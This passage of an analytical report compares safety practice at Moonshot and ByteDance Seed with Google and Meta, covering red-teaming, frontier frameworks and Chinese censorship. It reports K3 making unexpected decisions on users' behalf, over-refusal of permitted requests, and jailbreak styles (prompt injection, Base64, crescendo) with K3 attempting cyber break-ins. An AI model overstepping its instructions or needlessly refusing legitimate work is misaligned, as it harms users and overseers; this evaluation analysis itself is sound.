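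Several labs moved to checkable rewards within a few months of each other, whether or not they had a new head from Google, which also makes it hard to credit the change at Seed to its new head. DeepSeek, whose leaders mostly trained in China, moved first, and Moonshot's k1.5 came out in the same month as DeepSeek's R1.

A later Seed method would change this conclusion if it matched an unusual feature of Gemini's training that neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba had published. A year or more into the job, Wu had the time and authority to introduce one.

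### Who controls post-training at Seed

The South China Morning Post learned from ByteDance staff that three senior people were reporting to Wu within days of his arrival. They were Li Hang, who headed research; Xiang Liang, who had led development of the Doubao language model; and Huang Wenhao, a co-founder of the start-up 01.ai who had joined ByteDance in 2024. Li and Xiang had previously reported to Zhu Wenjia. ByteDance told Pandaily that Wu would concentrate on basic research and Zhu on applications.

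Preference training involves both research and product decisions. Designing a better grader is research, while deciding how Doubao should talk to a lonely teenager is a product decision, and Zhu seems to have been responsible for the product decisions in 2025. Yicai Global reports that he joined ByteDance in 2015 and had run its news app, Toutiao, and TikTok's research and development. So ByteDance's hire from Google had authority over Seed's algorithms before he had much over Doubao.

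That changed in August 2026, when Seed set up four departments. TechNode lists them, and a machine-translated news item on the brokerage site Webull gives their duties:

- Pretrain Data merges the teams that had collected text, code, images and speech separately.
- Horizon RL brings together post-training staff from the reasoning and vision groups, and works on raising the models' basic intelligence through reinforcement learning. The name is older than the department, since ByteDance Seed's *LLM*, a recruitment page from 2025, already describes a Horizon team.
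- Product Posttrain-Work, under Qin Yujia, trains models for business tasks and office agents.
- Product Posttrain-Chat handles conversation for consumers. It is Zhu's former application team under a new name.

All four heads report to Wu, so Wu now has formal control over the department most closely involved in how Doubao behaves with users. If Zhu still runs the chat team, he now works under someone who was his equal in 2025.

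The same reorganisation put a separate head in charge of AI *anquan* at Seed. The Webull item, which translates the word as "security", doesn't name the head or list the duties. The post may be a forerunner of the Model-Alignment & Preparedness department that Seed set up in October.

That post is separate from the one held by Wang Yinglei, also known as Adam Wang, who used to oversee platform responsibility and live streaming at TikTok. Wang runs a company-wide department that TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) puts on the same level as Seed. KrASIA's *After Seed and Flow, ByteDance builds a new AI unit around data* calls the department "data and security". Despite the name, its reported duties are almost all about data: finding, generating and cleaning it, setting standards and checking quality. Those duties still matter for preference training,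 because whoever sets the standards for training data can influence what labellers reward. The department, which does not belong to Wu, had already supplied Seed before becoming a top-level unit.

### Yu Bowen and other hires from Chinese labs

In March 2026, Seed reportedly hired Yu Bowen, who had led post-training for Alibaba's Qwen. Yicai Global's *Qwen AI Head Quits* says he left Alibaba on 2 March, two days before Qwen's technical lead, Lin Junyang, announced his own departure. By 13 March, KrASIA's *ByteDance hires former Qwen lead* reported that he was at Seed, overseeing post-training for visual models and for interaction that mixes text, images and other media. ByteDance had not confirmed this.

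Yu had joined Alibaba as a new graduate and worked on Qwen from its early days. He could bring Seed the same kind of unpublished experience that a returnee could bring from Google, but from a lab with similar users and under the same Chinese rules. Within a few weeks, Zhou Hao, who had come from Google, took over Qwen's post-training, and Yu, its former head, joined Seed, whose research chief had also come from Google. If Seed and Qwen now grow more alike, the common influence could be Google, Alibaba or the papers both labs read.

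Zhou Chang made a similar move before Yu. Once technical head of Alibaba's large model, he left for ByteDance in 2024 to lead visual models for Doubao, according to Caixin Global's *Alibaba's AI Model Chief Resigns* (2026). AASTOCKS, relaying the Chinese outlet LatePost, reports that the robotics team now also answers to him instead of Li Hang, who has become an adviser. Jia Xianyan's career is more relevant to reinforcement learning. He built the systems that Alibaba used to train Qwen with reinforcement learning, left in 2024, and now leads the same kind of engineering at Seed.

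Seed may have hired from DeepSeek as well as drawing on its papers. labindex's *ByteDance Seed*, an unofficial directory, lists Guo Daya as joining in April 2026. Guo worked on R1 and co-wrote the paper that introduced GRPO. If the entry is right, he arrived about a year after Seed built DAPO on that algorithm.

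## Do Moonshot and ByteDance red-team and report as Google and Meta do?

Moonshot red-teams with the same kinds of methods as Google and Meta, but it has published less about the results since Kimi K2. ByteDance Seed did not set up a department for this kind of work until October 2026. Google and Meta have also published rules for which test results would hold back a release, and neither Chinese company is known to have any.

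### How Moonshot attacked K2 during training

Moonshot's automated red-teaming used an attack model, a target model and a judge model. It started with prompts that people wrote about common risks such as violence, fraud and discrimination. The attack model then rewrote these prompts over several rounds, for instance by framing a request as role-play, a story or an academic discussion.

The judge follows a rubric and gives a yes-or-no verdict. In *Kimi K2*, Moonshot doesn't explain how it turns the verdict into a reward, though the obvious way is to reward answers that defeat the attack. That would encourage over-refusal unless the training also included harmless prompts, and Moonshot mentions none in its account of safety training. It also doesn't report the number of starting prompts or the attacks' success rate before and after training, so outsiders can't tell how much the training helped.

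Moonshot could have built its automated red-teaming system from published research, without anyone from an American lab. In 2022, DeepMind researchers published a method for attacking one language model with another. A University of Pennsylvania team's 2023 method, PAIR, uses the same three roles as Moonshot's system: attacker, target and judge.

### K2's safety test

Moonshot tested the finished model with Promptfoo, an open-source tool that generates hostile prompts and analyses the replies. The test covered 47 topics in five categories: harmful content, crime, misinformation, privacy and security. Moonshot combined each topic with several styles of attack and generated three prompts for each combination, or six where the tool worked in both English and Chinese. People reviewed the results, and a single reviewer handled each test set to keep the judgements consistent.

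Moonshot reports the percentage of prompts on which each model behaved acceptably. The table averages its five categories, counting each equally.

| Style of attack | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 95 | 92 | 91 | 97 |
| Request in Base64, a text encoding | 96 | 91 | 89 | 97 |
| Prompt injection (text meant to override the model's instructions) | 89 | 95 | 85 | 93 |
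| Iterative jailbreak (a prompt revised again and again) | 67 | 61 | 64 | 74 |
| Crescendo (a conversation that escalates gradually) | 74 | 68 | 75 | 83 |
| All styles | 84 | 81 | 81 | 89 |

Alibaba's Qwen3 did best overall, and K2 came second. Moonshot highlights K2's strongest result, 92% on harmful content under iterative jailbreak, where the next-best model scored 75%. Under the same style of attack, K2 did worst of the four on privacy, scoring 77% while the others all scored above 93%. Its pass rate on security was only 44%, the same as DeepSeek-R1's and far below Qwen3's 78%.

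Some of these differences amount to only a few prompts. The crime category has 11 topics and, judging by the published percentages, probably six prompts for each, or 66 in total. On that count, K2 passed 38 under iterative jailbreak and Qwen3 passed 35. With so few prompts, K2's true pass rate could be between about 45% and 70%.

The crime category includes chemical and biological weapons and child exploitation, but also copyright. K2 failed on 28 of the 66 prompts, and the published average doesn't show whether those failures involved weapons or copyright, which matters most for judging the risk of catastrophic misuse. K2 faced at most 30 prompts on chemical and biological weapons, six for each style of attack.

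The high scores for Base64 may be misleading too. Moonshot concludes that encoding a request barely affects a model's defences, but a model that can't make sense of the encoded text would also pass. Moonshot acknowledges a similar problem with prompts rewritten many times, which can lose their harmful meaning.

Moonshot compared K2's safety only with that of other Chinese models. In its capability tests, it included Claude, GPT-4.1 and Gemini, and it compared K2 before post-training with Meta's open-weight Llama 4. For safety, it chose only "other open-source LLMs" and left out Llama, so the test can't show whether K2 resists attacks as well as an American model.

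Moonshot also writes that tests involving misuse of outside tools are better suited to agents and may have limited relevance to "base LLMs". This is odd, because Moonshot trained K2 on thousands of simulated tools and advertises it as a model for agents.

The topics came largely with the tool. They include CyberSecEval, a set of security tests from Meta, along with "competitor endorsement" and "unsupervised contracts", which are mainly worries for a company running a customer-service bot. The resemblance to Western red-teaming comes from software that anyone can download, so we can learn almost nothing from it about Yang's years in the United States.

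### K2.5 and K3

In *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot reports benchmarks in six areas: reasoning and general knowledge, coding, agentic tasks, images, video, and computer use. None covers safety, and independent evaluators have noted that Moonshot released the model without a safety evaluation.

One of the coding benchmarks, CyberGym, does measure something a safety team would want to know. It asks a model to find known vulnerabilities in real software from a general description of the weakness. K2.5 scored 41.3, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's 39.9 and below Claude Opus 4.5's 50.6. Moonshot presents the score as a strength in "security-oriented software analysis". Defenders need this skill, but attackers can use it too, and Moonshot doesn't discuss that.

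*Kimi K3*, Moonshot's model card for K3, reports results for reasoning, coding, agentic work and vision, but again none for safety. It mentions refusals only in the notes on how Moonshot tested other companies' models. On Moonshot's in-house benchmark of 80 coding tasks, some about cybersecurity, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused one task and passed 13 to a fallback, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10. Moonshot gives no refusal count for K3.

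Those refusals probably affected the ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64.8 on this benchmark and K3 scored 72.9. If the score is an average over tasks and each refusal counted as zero, Sol averaged about 74 on the 70 tasks it attempted, so its safeguards could account for K3's entire lead. Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the numbers, which many developers would have left out, but it treats refusals as a disadvantage in a coding contest and doesn't discuss whether K3 should have refused any of the tasks.

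In its launch post, *Kimi K3*, Moonshot does admit to a behaviour that Western labs would call an alignment problem. Under "excessive proactiveness", it warns that K3 "may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf" when it runs into a small obstacle or an ambiguous request. Moonshot attributes this to training on long, difficult tasks, and advises users who need firm boundaries to write stricter instructions. It gives no figure for how often this happens.

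Outsiders tested K3 for dangerous capabilities within a week of its launch. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes two main tests. In one, models had to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 never gained full control of a target, while the most capable models did so with an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

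The other test was a simulated break-in to a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes conclude that K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone gives it a way in, though the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

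K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards of the American closed models to measure their full ability, so the test doesn't show how often those models would have refused.

Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July and promised to release the weights by 27 July. The institutes published their assessment on 23 July, which left four days to act on the findings before the promised date. A company can add a filter to a service it runs itself, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

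### What ByteDance has published

ByteDance had researchers working on safety well before it hired Wu from Google. In August 2023 Yang Liu and colleagues at ByteDance's research arm published *Trustworthy LLMs*, a survey of how to judge whether a model is aligned. It covers seven areas: reliability, safety, fairness, resistance to misuse, explainability and reasoning, social norms, and robustness. The survey splits these into 29 narrower topics and tests several widely used models on eight of them. Models with more alignment training generally did better, but the benefit varied by topic.

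The survey came out 18 months before Wu arrived, so the interest it shows did not come from him. But it is a research paper about language models in general and doesn't commit ByteDance to testing Doubao in any particular way.

The department that Seed set up in October 2026 is closer to what Google and Meta have, since its duties include building evaluations and guarding against chemical, nuclear and similar risks. Wu had been at ByteDance for about 20 months by then and ran Seed's research, so he could have influenced the department. But its English name, Model-Alignment & Preparedness, suggests OpenAI's influence. "Preparedness" is OpenAI's term, from the framework it published in December 2023, while Google calls its equivalent "frontier safety". The name is weak evidence, though, since someone at ByteDance could have picked the better-known word.

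### Google's and Meta's rules

Google DeepMind first published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. It defines "critical capability levels", which are levels of ability that could lead to severe harm without further protection. The September 2025 version covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, the automation of AI research, and models that might undermine human control. Google sets an alert threshold below each level so that it has warning before a model reaches it. When a model reaches a critical level, Google is supposed to review the case for its safety before releasing it.

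Gemini 2.5 Pro reached one of these alert thresholds, for cyberattacks, in 2025. Google judged that the model had not reached the critical level, but said it would increase its work on protections. For Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025, Google published a separate report on the framework's tests. It also gave UK AISI early access to the model and obtained assessments from outside firms, including Apollo Research.

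Wu worked at Google during the first nine months of its framework, so he could have brought the idea to ByteDance. Yang finished his internships years before Google or Meta had such rules.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. It sorts models by how much they would help someone cause a catastrophe. Meta promised to stop developing a model that would uniquely enable such a catastrophe if it couldn't reduce the risk. It also promised not to release a model that gave significant help until it had reduced the risk to a moderate level. In April 2026, with its Muse Spark model, Meta moved to a revised version, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Apollo Research tested Muse Spark.

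K3 might well have passed Meta's 2025 rules. One of the cyber outcomes in that framework was a fully automated break-in to a corporate network protected to best-practice standards, whereas K3 succeeded once in ten attempts against a network that nobody was defending. Without a framework, Moonshot hadn't told anyone in advance which result would have stopped the release, but that doesn't mean it released a model Meta would have held back.

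| | Google | Meta | Moonshot | ByteDance Seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities before release | Yes, against its framework | Yes, against its framework | Jailbreak tests for K2; CyberGym for K2.5, reported as a coding skill | Evaluations planned by the October 2026 department |
| Outside testers | UK AISI, Apollo Research and others (Gemini 3 Pro) | Apollo Research (Muse Spark) | UK AISI and CAISI, after K3's launch | None known |
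| Published thresholds | Since May 2024 | Since February 2025 | None known | None known |
| Conditions for release | Safety review once a model reaches a critical level | No release at high risk until Meta reduces it | None known; Moonshot announced a date for K3's weights at launch | None known |

"None known" leaves open the possibility that Moonshot and ByteDance have internal thresholds, just as they could run safety tests that they don't publish. But outsiders can hold a company only to the rules it has made public.

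The American rules also have weaknesses. Google and Meta set the thresholds, run most of the tests and decide whether a model has crossed them. They can rewrite the rules too, and both have. In March 2025, Google opened an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public about three weeks before it published a model card. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking an international promise.

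### Who signed what

Sixteen companies, including Google and Meta, made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Zhipu, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among them. Four more companies joined later, and two of these, 01.AI and MiniMax, are Chinese. Moonshot and ByteDance did not sign.

Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework was to define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and the company agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that point. By the end of 2025, the American evaluation group METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks, and none of the three Chinese signatories was among them.

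In December 2024, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and a ByteDance subsidiary signed a pledge from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body. The 17 initial signatories promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about what their models can do, and invest in safety research. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the pledge didn't require companies to name a level of risk at which they would stop.

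About two months before Wu came from Google to head ByteDance's research, the company's subsidiary signed a Chinese agreement that publicly committed it to red-teaming.

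## What do these models refuse, and who decides?

Kimi and Doubao often refuse political requests about China, and Chinese regulators decide much of what counts as sensitive. Chinese rules give companies far more discretion over dangerous requests, such as help with attacking a computer network, so a leader's years at Google or Meta could have more influence on how models handle them. But Moonshot's K3 resists such requests less than the leading American models seem to.

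A model's overall refusal rate doesn't show whether it refuses out of caution or because of censorship. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models will help with influence campaigns, found that Chinese models complied less often than most Western ones. To find out why, the researchers added 50 factually grounded claims critical of the Chinese government, such as that Taiwan is in practice an independent nation. Compared with harmless political claims, compliance fell by less than 10 percentage points for ten of the 19 models, but from 96% to 18% for a DeepSeek model. A lab can therefore look careful on a safety test partly because its models avoid Chinese politics.

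### Dangerous requests

In July 2026, a joint test by UK AISI and CAISI showed that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write software attacks or break into a simulated company network. The institutes ran only some of their usual tests, all on cyberattacks, because of how Moonshot hosted the model, so the result doesn't show how K3 handles questions about chemical or biological weapons. They didn't publish the share of requests that K3 refused.

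The comparison with American models is indirect. The institutes tested the American closed models without their system-level safeguards, which suggests that the safeguards would have interfered with the tests. The institutes report no such obstacle with K3. GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals on Moonshot's own coding benchmark also suggest that American models are more restrictive than K3. Neither result shows how often an American model would refuse a determined attacker.

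K3 is also less capable at cyberattacks than the best American models. Four closed models had already completed the simulated break-in, and the two most reliable succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts, while K3 succeeded in one. But K3 scored 32% on the software attacks, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model for cyberattacks the month before. For someone whose requests the American models refuse, K3 may be the most capable model that will still help.

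In a separate evaluation, CAISI found that the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, like K3's, allowed help with developing software attacks. They also blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models used for comparison, though GLM-5.2 seemed harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models. Blocking fewer biology questions is worse only if the answers would help someone do harm. Medical students also ask about dangerous pathogens, and a model that refused them all would be over-refusing.

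### What Chinese law requires

The rules on political content are much more explicit. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes the main one, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability.

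Article 17 covers services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes general chatbots. Before opening such a service to the public, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Under Article 21, violators face the penalties in China's existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information.

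Filing has become routine. According to the CAC, 238 services completed it in 2024, and the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS) puts the number registered by November 2025 at 611.

The CAC also checks models after launch, and its audits have focused heavily on how the models answer politically sensitive questions. During a campaign from April to July 2025, the regulator reported that Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that companies including 360 had become more accurate at blocking political and pornographic content. As with social media, the state sets the limits and each company builds its own tools to enforce them.

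### The pass marks

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard, turns these broad prohibitions into numbers. It sets basic *anquan* requirements for generative AI services and took effect on 1 November 2025. It is a recommended standard, and its translators at Georgetown University doubt how far regulators can enforce its stricter parts. But its stated purposes include supporting the filing process, so a company that needs approval has good reason to meet it.

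Its suggested assessment uses three banks of test questions, which the assessor must update at least once a month.

| Question bank | Minimum size | What it must cover | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General output | 2,000 | All 31 listed risks, from subversion to leaked trade secrets | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of the risks (900 of 1,000) |
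| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 17 risks, political and discriminatory | 300 | At least 95% refused (285 of 300) |
| Questions the model must answer | 500 | 13 subjects, including China's political system, history and ethnic groups | 300 | At most 5% refused (15 of 300) |

The suggested method tests a random sample of at least 300 from a company's bank of 500 forbidden questions, so 285 refusals can be enough. Testing the whole bank would require 475.

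Because the test uses a sample of questions, companies have a reason to aim higher than 95%. A model that refuses 95% of forbidden questions on average would pass a 300-question test, which requires 285 refusals, only about 57% of the time. A model that refuses 97% would pass about 98% of the time.

The bank of questions that a model must answer guards against over-refusal. Under the standard, companies should refuse obviously extreme questions and obvious attempts to draw out illegal content, but "all other questions shall be answered". A model that refused every question that mentioned Chinese history would fail. Western developers also measure over-refusal, but the drafters need not have copied them, because anyone who tests only for refusals will soon notice that a model can get a perfect score by refusing everything.

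The 17 risks in the refusal test reflect the state's priorities. Nine are forms of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex or age. The test classes the other eight as violations of socialist core values, including subversion, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and harmful false information. None of the 17 is about building weapons or attacking computers. The closest are the promotion of terrorism and a catch-all for anything else the law prohibits.

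The standard requires at least 20 questions for each risk, which takes up 340 of the 500 questions. An assessor could use some of the other 160 for weapons and hacking, but the standard doesn't require any. A model could therefore pass the refusal test while helping any user who asked for a cyberattack. The general output test might catch some of this, since its 31 risks include endangering another person's health, but that category is broad and needs only 20 questions.

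Several competitors of Moonshot and ByteDance helped draft the standard, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Neither Moonshot nor ByteDance is on the list of drafting organisations, but both must meet the standard.

The standard also gives companies a reason to train refusals into the model itself, because it defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any further processing. A company that relied on an outside filter to catch forbidden answers could therefore fail to meet the standard. Companies must still use outside filters to screen what users type, and the suggested assessment includes a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly.

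### How Kimi answers political questions

In November 2025 CAISI tested how far K2 Thinking, the reasoning version of Kimi K2, agreed with the Chinese Communist Party. When questioned in Chinese, the model supported an average of about 26% of the Party's talking points. The average was about 7% in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI describes the model as highly censored in Chinese, similar to DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model it had tested.

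CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, which has an interest in how Chinese models compare with American ones, so independent tests are a useful check. Its score measures whether models repeat talking points, so it could miss refusals, such as declining to discuss Tiananmen.

Chinese rules can't fully explain why the Chinese score is almost four times the English one, because the standard requires question banks in every language a service supports. Training data is probably part of the explanation. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus also gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. OpenAI and Anthropic have no reason to train for Chinese political approval, but they do train on Chinese text, which decades of censorship have shaped.

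In a study published in the peer-reviewed journal *PNAS Nexus* in February 2026, Pan and Xu tested how much the training text can explain. They compared four Chinese models with five from outside China, asking each model 145 questions about Chinese politics in 100 separate conversations per question. The questions came from Human Rights Watch reports, events that censors had removed from social media, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually.

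When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and Zhipu's early model ChatGLM 10%. Models from outside China refused between 0% and 2.8%. All the models refused more in Chinese than in English, which would fit with the training text playing a part, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models.

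On 30 less sensitive topics, about which Chinese people can find information on Baidu, the gap between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller. This suggests that lower capability or general caution isn't the whole explanation for Chinese models' higher refusal rates. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was the only one of the four that predated the Interim Measures. This fits the idea that regulation caused the refusals, but Pan and Xu caution that ChatGLM's academic origins may explain its openness instead, and they don't claim to have shown that the law caused the differences.

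Their sample included neither Kimi nor Doubao, and three of the four Chinese models dated from 2023. They also found censorship that counting refusals would miss. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace laureate, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. A user who knew nothing about Liu might believe this, whereas a refusal would at least show that something was missing.

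CEIAS found another form of evasion when it asked about human rights, opposition movements and minorities in other countries. Some Chinese models stopped discussing the country and repeated China's official positions instead. Kimi switched to Party messaging in about a third of its answers on politically sensitive topics, and DeepSeek in about a quarter. This happened regardless of the country's relations with China, so the rules seem to affect answers that Chinese regulators had little reason to worry about.

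### The same request about China and about somewhere else

In a September 2026 preprint, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues tested ten models, including Kimi and Doubao. They kept each political request the same and changed only whether it was set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented country. If a user asks for help organising a march, a model that avoids helping with marches in general should refuse wherever the march takes place, while one that follows Chinese political rules should refuse more often when it takes place in China.

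In English, Kimi K2.6 refused 84.7% of the requests about China and 11.1% of the same requests about a foreign country. Doubao refused 98.6% and 61.1%. Kimi's gap is 74 points and Doubao's is 38, but Doubao refused so many of the foreign requests that its gap could not have exceeded 39 points.

Odds, meaning refusals divided by non-refusals, avoid this problem. Kimi's odds of refusing were about 0.12 to 1 for requests about other countries and 5.5 to 1 for requests about China, which is about 44 times higher. Doubao's were 1.6 to 1 and about 70 to 1, which is about 45 times higher. Doubao's multiple is imprecise because it depends on the one or two in every hundred requests about China that the model didn't refuse. Still, a mention of China seems to affect both models similarly, and the main difference seems to be that Doubao is much more reluctant to help with politics anywhere.

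A second experiment varied the purpose of the request. Chinese models refused more often when a request could help people act together than when it only expressed an opinion, even if the action was a peaceful rally in support of the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors often left harsh criticism of officials online but removed posts that might bring people onto the streets.

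The models' special sensitivity to collective action in China suggests a Chinese origin, because it closely matches Chinese censorship and a lab would have no obvious reason to learn it from Google or Meta. A general reluctance to discuss politics would be weaker evidence, since it could come from any cautious company, in California or Beijing.

The models also refuse some criticism that has nothing to do with organising people, so they are stricter than that theory of censorship would suggest. Liu and colleagues think companies may have an incentive to refuse more than regulators require. Regulators can punish a company for an answer they consider forbidden, and refusing too much is often easier than separating forbidden answers from allowed ones.

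Their experiments can't show which step of a model's development produced the pattern, and the overall gap between Chinese and American models depends on which models are in the comparison.

### Doubao's filters

ByteDance's political restrictions predate Wu's arrival from Google. The company received government approval and released its first publicly available AI product in August 2023, about 18 months before he joined.

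The best evidence on how Doubao's restrictions worked is *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026), a peer-reviewed study by Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues of the filters around five Chinese chatbots. In March 2025 they asked each chatbot 80 potentially sensitive questions in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, and repeated each of the 240 prompts five times. Doubao's filters blocked 14 of the 240 prompts at least once, and Kimi's blocked 117.

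| Language | Blocked by Kimi (of 80) | Blocked by Doubao (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 37 | 3 |
| Simplified Chinese | 39 | 5 |
| Traditional Chinese | 41 | 6 |

Kimi blocked more questions than any of the other four services except Baidu's, and Doubao blocked the fewest. Both Kimi and Doubao blocked a question about what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, in both Simplified and Traditional Chinese. Kimi's filter also blocked "Who is the leader of China?" in Simplified Chinese before the model could answer. A rule against subversion hardly requires blocking that question, and the national standard, which was not yet in force, calls for models to answer ordinary questions about China.

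The filters could act before a model answered or while it was writing. Blocks on the question were very consistent across attempts, but blocks on the answer varied, presumably because the model worded its answer differently each time. Kimi also blocked some questions after it had searched the web. In earlier tests from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, the researchers saw the same blocks on questions in all three places, so the restrictions also reached users outside mainland China.

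Doubao's low count doesn't show that it is the most open service. Ablove and colleagues counted a refusal by Doubao as a block only when the service also sent a notice suggesting a change of subject, so they left out refusals that came from the model's training without such a notice. In Liu and colleagues' test, Doubao refused nearly every request about China. This suggests that ByteDance may rely more on the model and Moonshot more on filters, but it is only a possibility because the studies took place about 18 months apart and used different questions.

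Wu had been at ByteDance for about three weeks when the filter tests began, so he is very unlikely to have designed the filters. ByteDance had been moderating its news and video platforms for years before he joined.

### Do filters and open weights make the comparison unfair?

A refusal can come from the model, the company's filter or whoever hosts the model. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) found this while testing models on questions about company reports. Eight models from Chinese providers refused 18 of 23,736 questions, and no model from elsewhere refused any. Most refusals occurred because the report mentioned a Chinese political leader. For example, the annual report of the liquor company Kweichow Moutai quotes Xi Jinping.

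Kimi K2.6 refused none of 20 questions in this study, but the researchers used it through another company's service, and Moonshot's own service might have blocked some of the questions. The study therefore recommends reporting a model's refusals together with the route used to reach it. Comparing Kimi on a third-party host with Doubao in ByteDance's app can't show that Moonshot trains its models to be more open.

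Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change it. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that models built from DeepSeek's and Moonshot's open models don't always keep the original censorship. One DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while a model distilled from it answered that the evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". CAISI notes that people who run an open-weight model themselves can also get around its safeguards against dangerous requests, however well those safeguards resist hostile prompts.

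These points weaken any comparison between K3 and closed American models. The protection on a closed model may come partly from filters the company controls, and a company that publishes weights knows it will lose that control. Moonshot may therefore see less value in strict refusals than OpenAI does, and an American company with open weights might reason the same way. It would be fairer to compare K3 with American open-weight models, or with closed ones that have every outside filter switched off.

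A clean test would run the same weights with the same settings and change only the filter. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), which is small and unreviewed, comes close by comparing K3 on Moonshot's own service, where the filter is on, with K3 on another host that has no filter. But the model reasoned before answering only in the first set-up, so any difference could come from the reasoning, the filter or both.

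For political requests, though, filters and open weights can't explain the whole pattern. Liu and colleagues found the gap between China and elsewhere even among open-weight models, which suggests that at least some of the restriction is in the weights and remains wherever people run them. They couldn't fully separate the effects of the model from those of the service around it. The national standard addresses unprocessed output, which gives companies a reason to build the restriction into the weights.

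Open weights are also a poor excuse for K3's help with cyberattacks when UK AISI and CAISI tested it in July. The weights were not yet due for release, so K3 was presumably still running on servers that Moonshot or a partner controlled, where Moonshot could have added a filter. The company clearly knew how to run one, since Kimi had blocked almost half of the political questions in Ablove and colleagues' test the year before.

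A cyber filter is harder to build than a political one. Blocking questions about Tiananmen takes little more than a list of words, but someone testing their own company's network may make the same request as someone breaking into another company's. American companies face the same difficulty, and some have accepted that their models will refuse legitimate work. Moonshot seems to have chosen differently, perhaps because no Chinese rule requires strict refusals and they would annoy the programmers it wants as customers.

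### What this means for Yang and Wu

Yang's and Wu's American careers explain little about their models' political refusals. Companies in China have to restrict this content whoever runs them, and the refusals match Chinese censorship in detail. Yang and Wu still have some influence over how their models refuse. Either could rely on training or filters, or have the model explain a refusal instead of giving a stock apology. Their American experience might affect those choices, but the tests don't show that it did.

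Their experience should matter more for dangerous requests, where the companies have more freedom. If years at Google or Meta reliably produced American habits, K3 should resist offensive cyber work about as much as Google's models do, and it doesn't appear to. That is weak evidence that Yang did not bring those habits with him. It reveals little about his character or opinions, because neither company had rules for this kind of risk when he was an intern. Meta, one of his former employers, also released open-weight models for years, so K3 departs less from Meta's practice than from OpenAI's.

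Wu could have brought Google's approach to such risks with him, but the published evidence on Doubao is mostly about politics and doesn't show whether his arrival changed how the model responds to requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. If his experience at Google affects what Doubao refuses, the effect is most likely to appear in the rules for model behaviour that Seed's new department is due to write.

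## Could the resemblance come from papers and copied outputs instead?

Published research is enough to explain why Chinese labs train on preferences in much the same way as American ones. Copied outputs explain the methods less well, because a model's answers don't show how its developer trained it. But training on those answers can pass on the model's manner and some of its values. American companies and officials accuse Moonshot of copying Claude and ChatGPT on a large scale. So far they have published counts and descriptions, but little that outsiders can check.

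### Data, methods and code that anyone could download

In April 2022 Anthropic released about 170,000 comparisons in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful or less harmful of two replies. In July 2023 researchers from Fudan University in Shanghai and ByteDance published a study of RLHF in which they trained an English reward model on these comparisons and a Chinese one on comparisons of their own. Wu would not leave Google for another year and a half. So the judgements of Anthropic's crowdworkers reached a reward model that ByteDance staff worked on without anyone having to change jobs.

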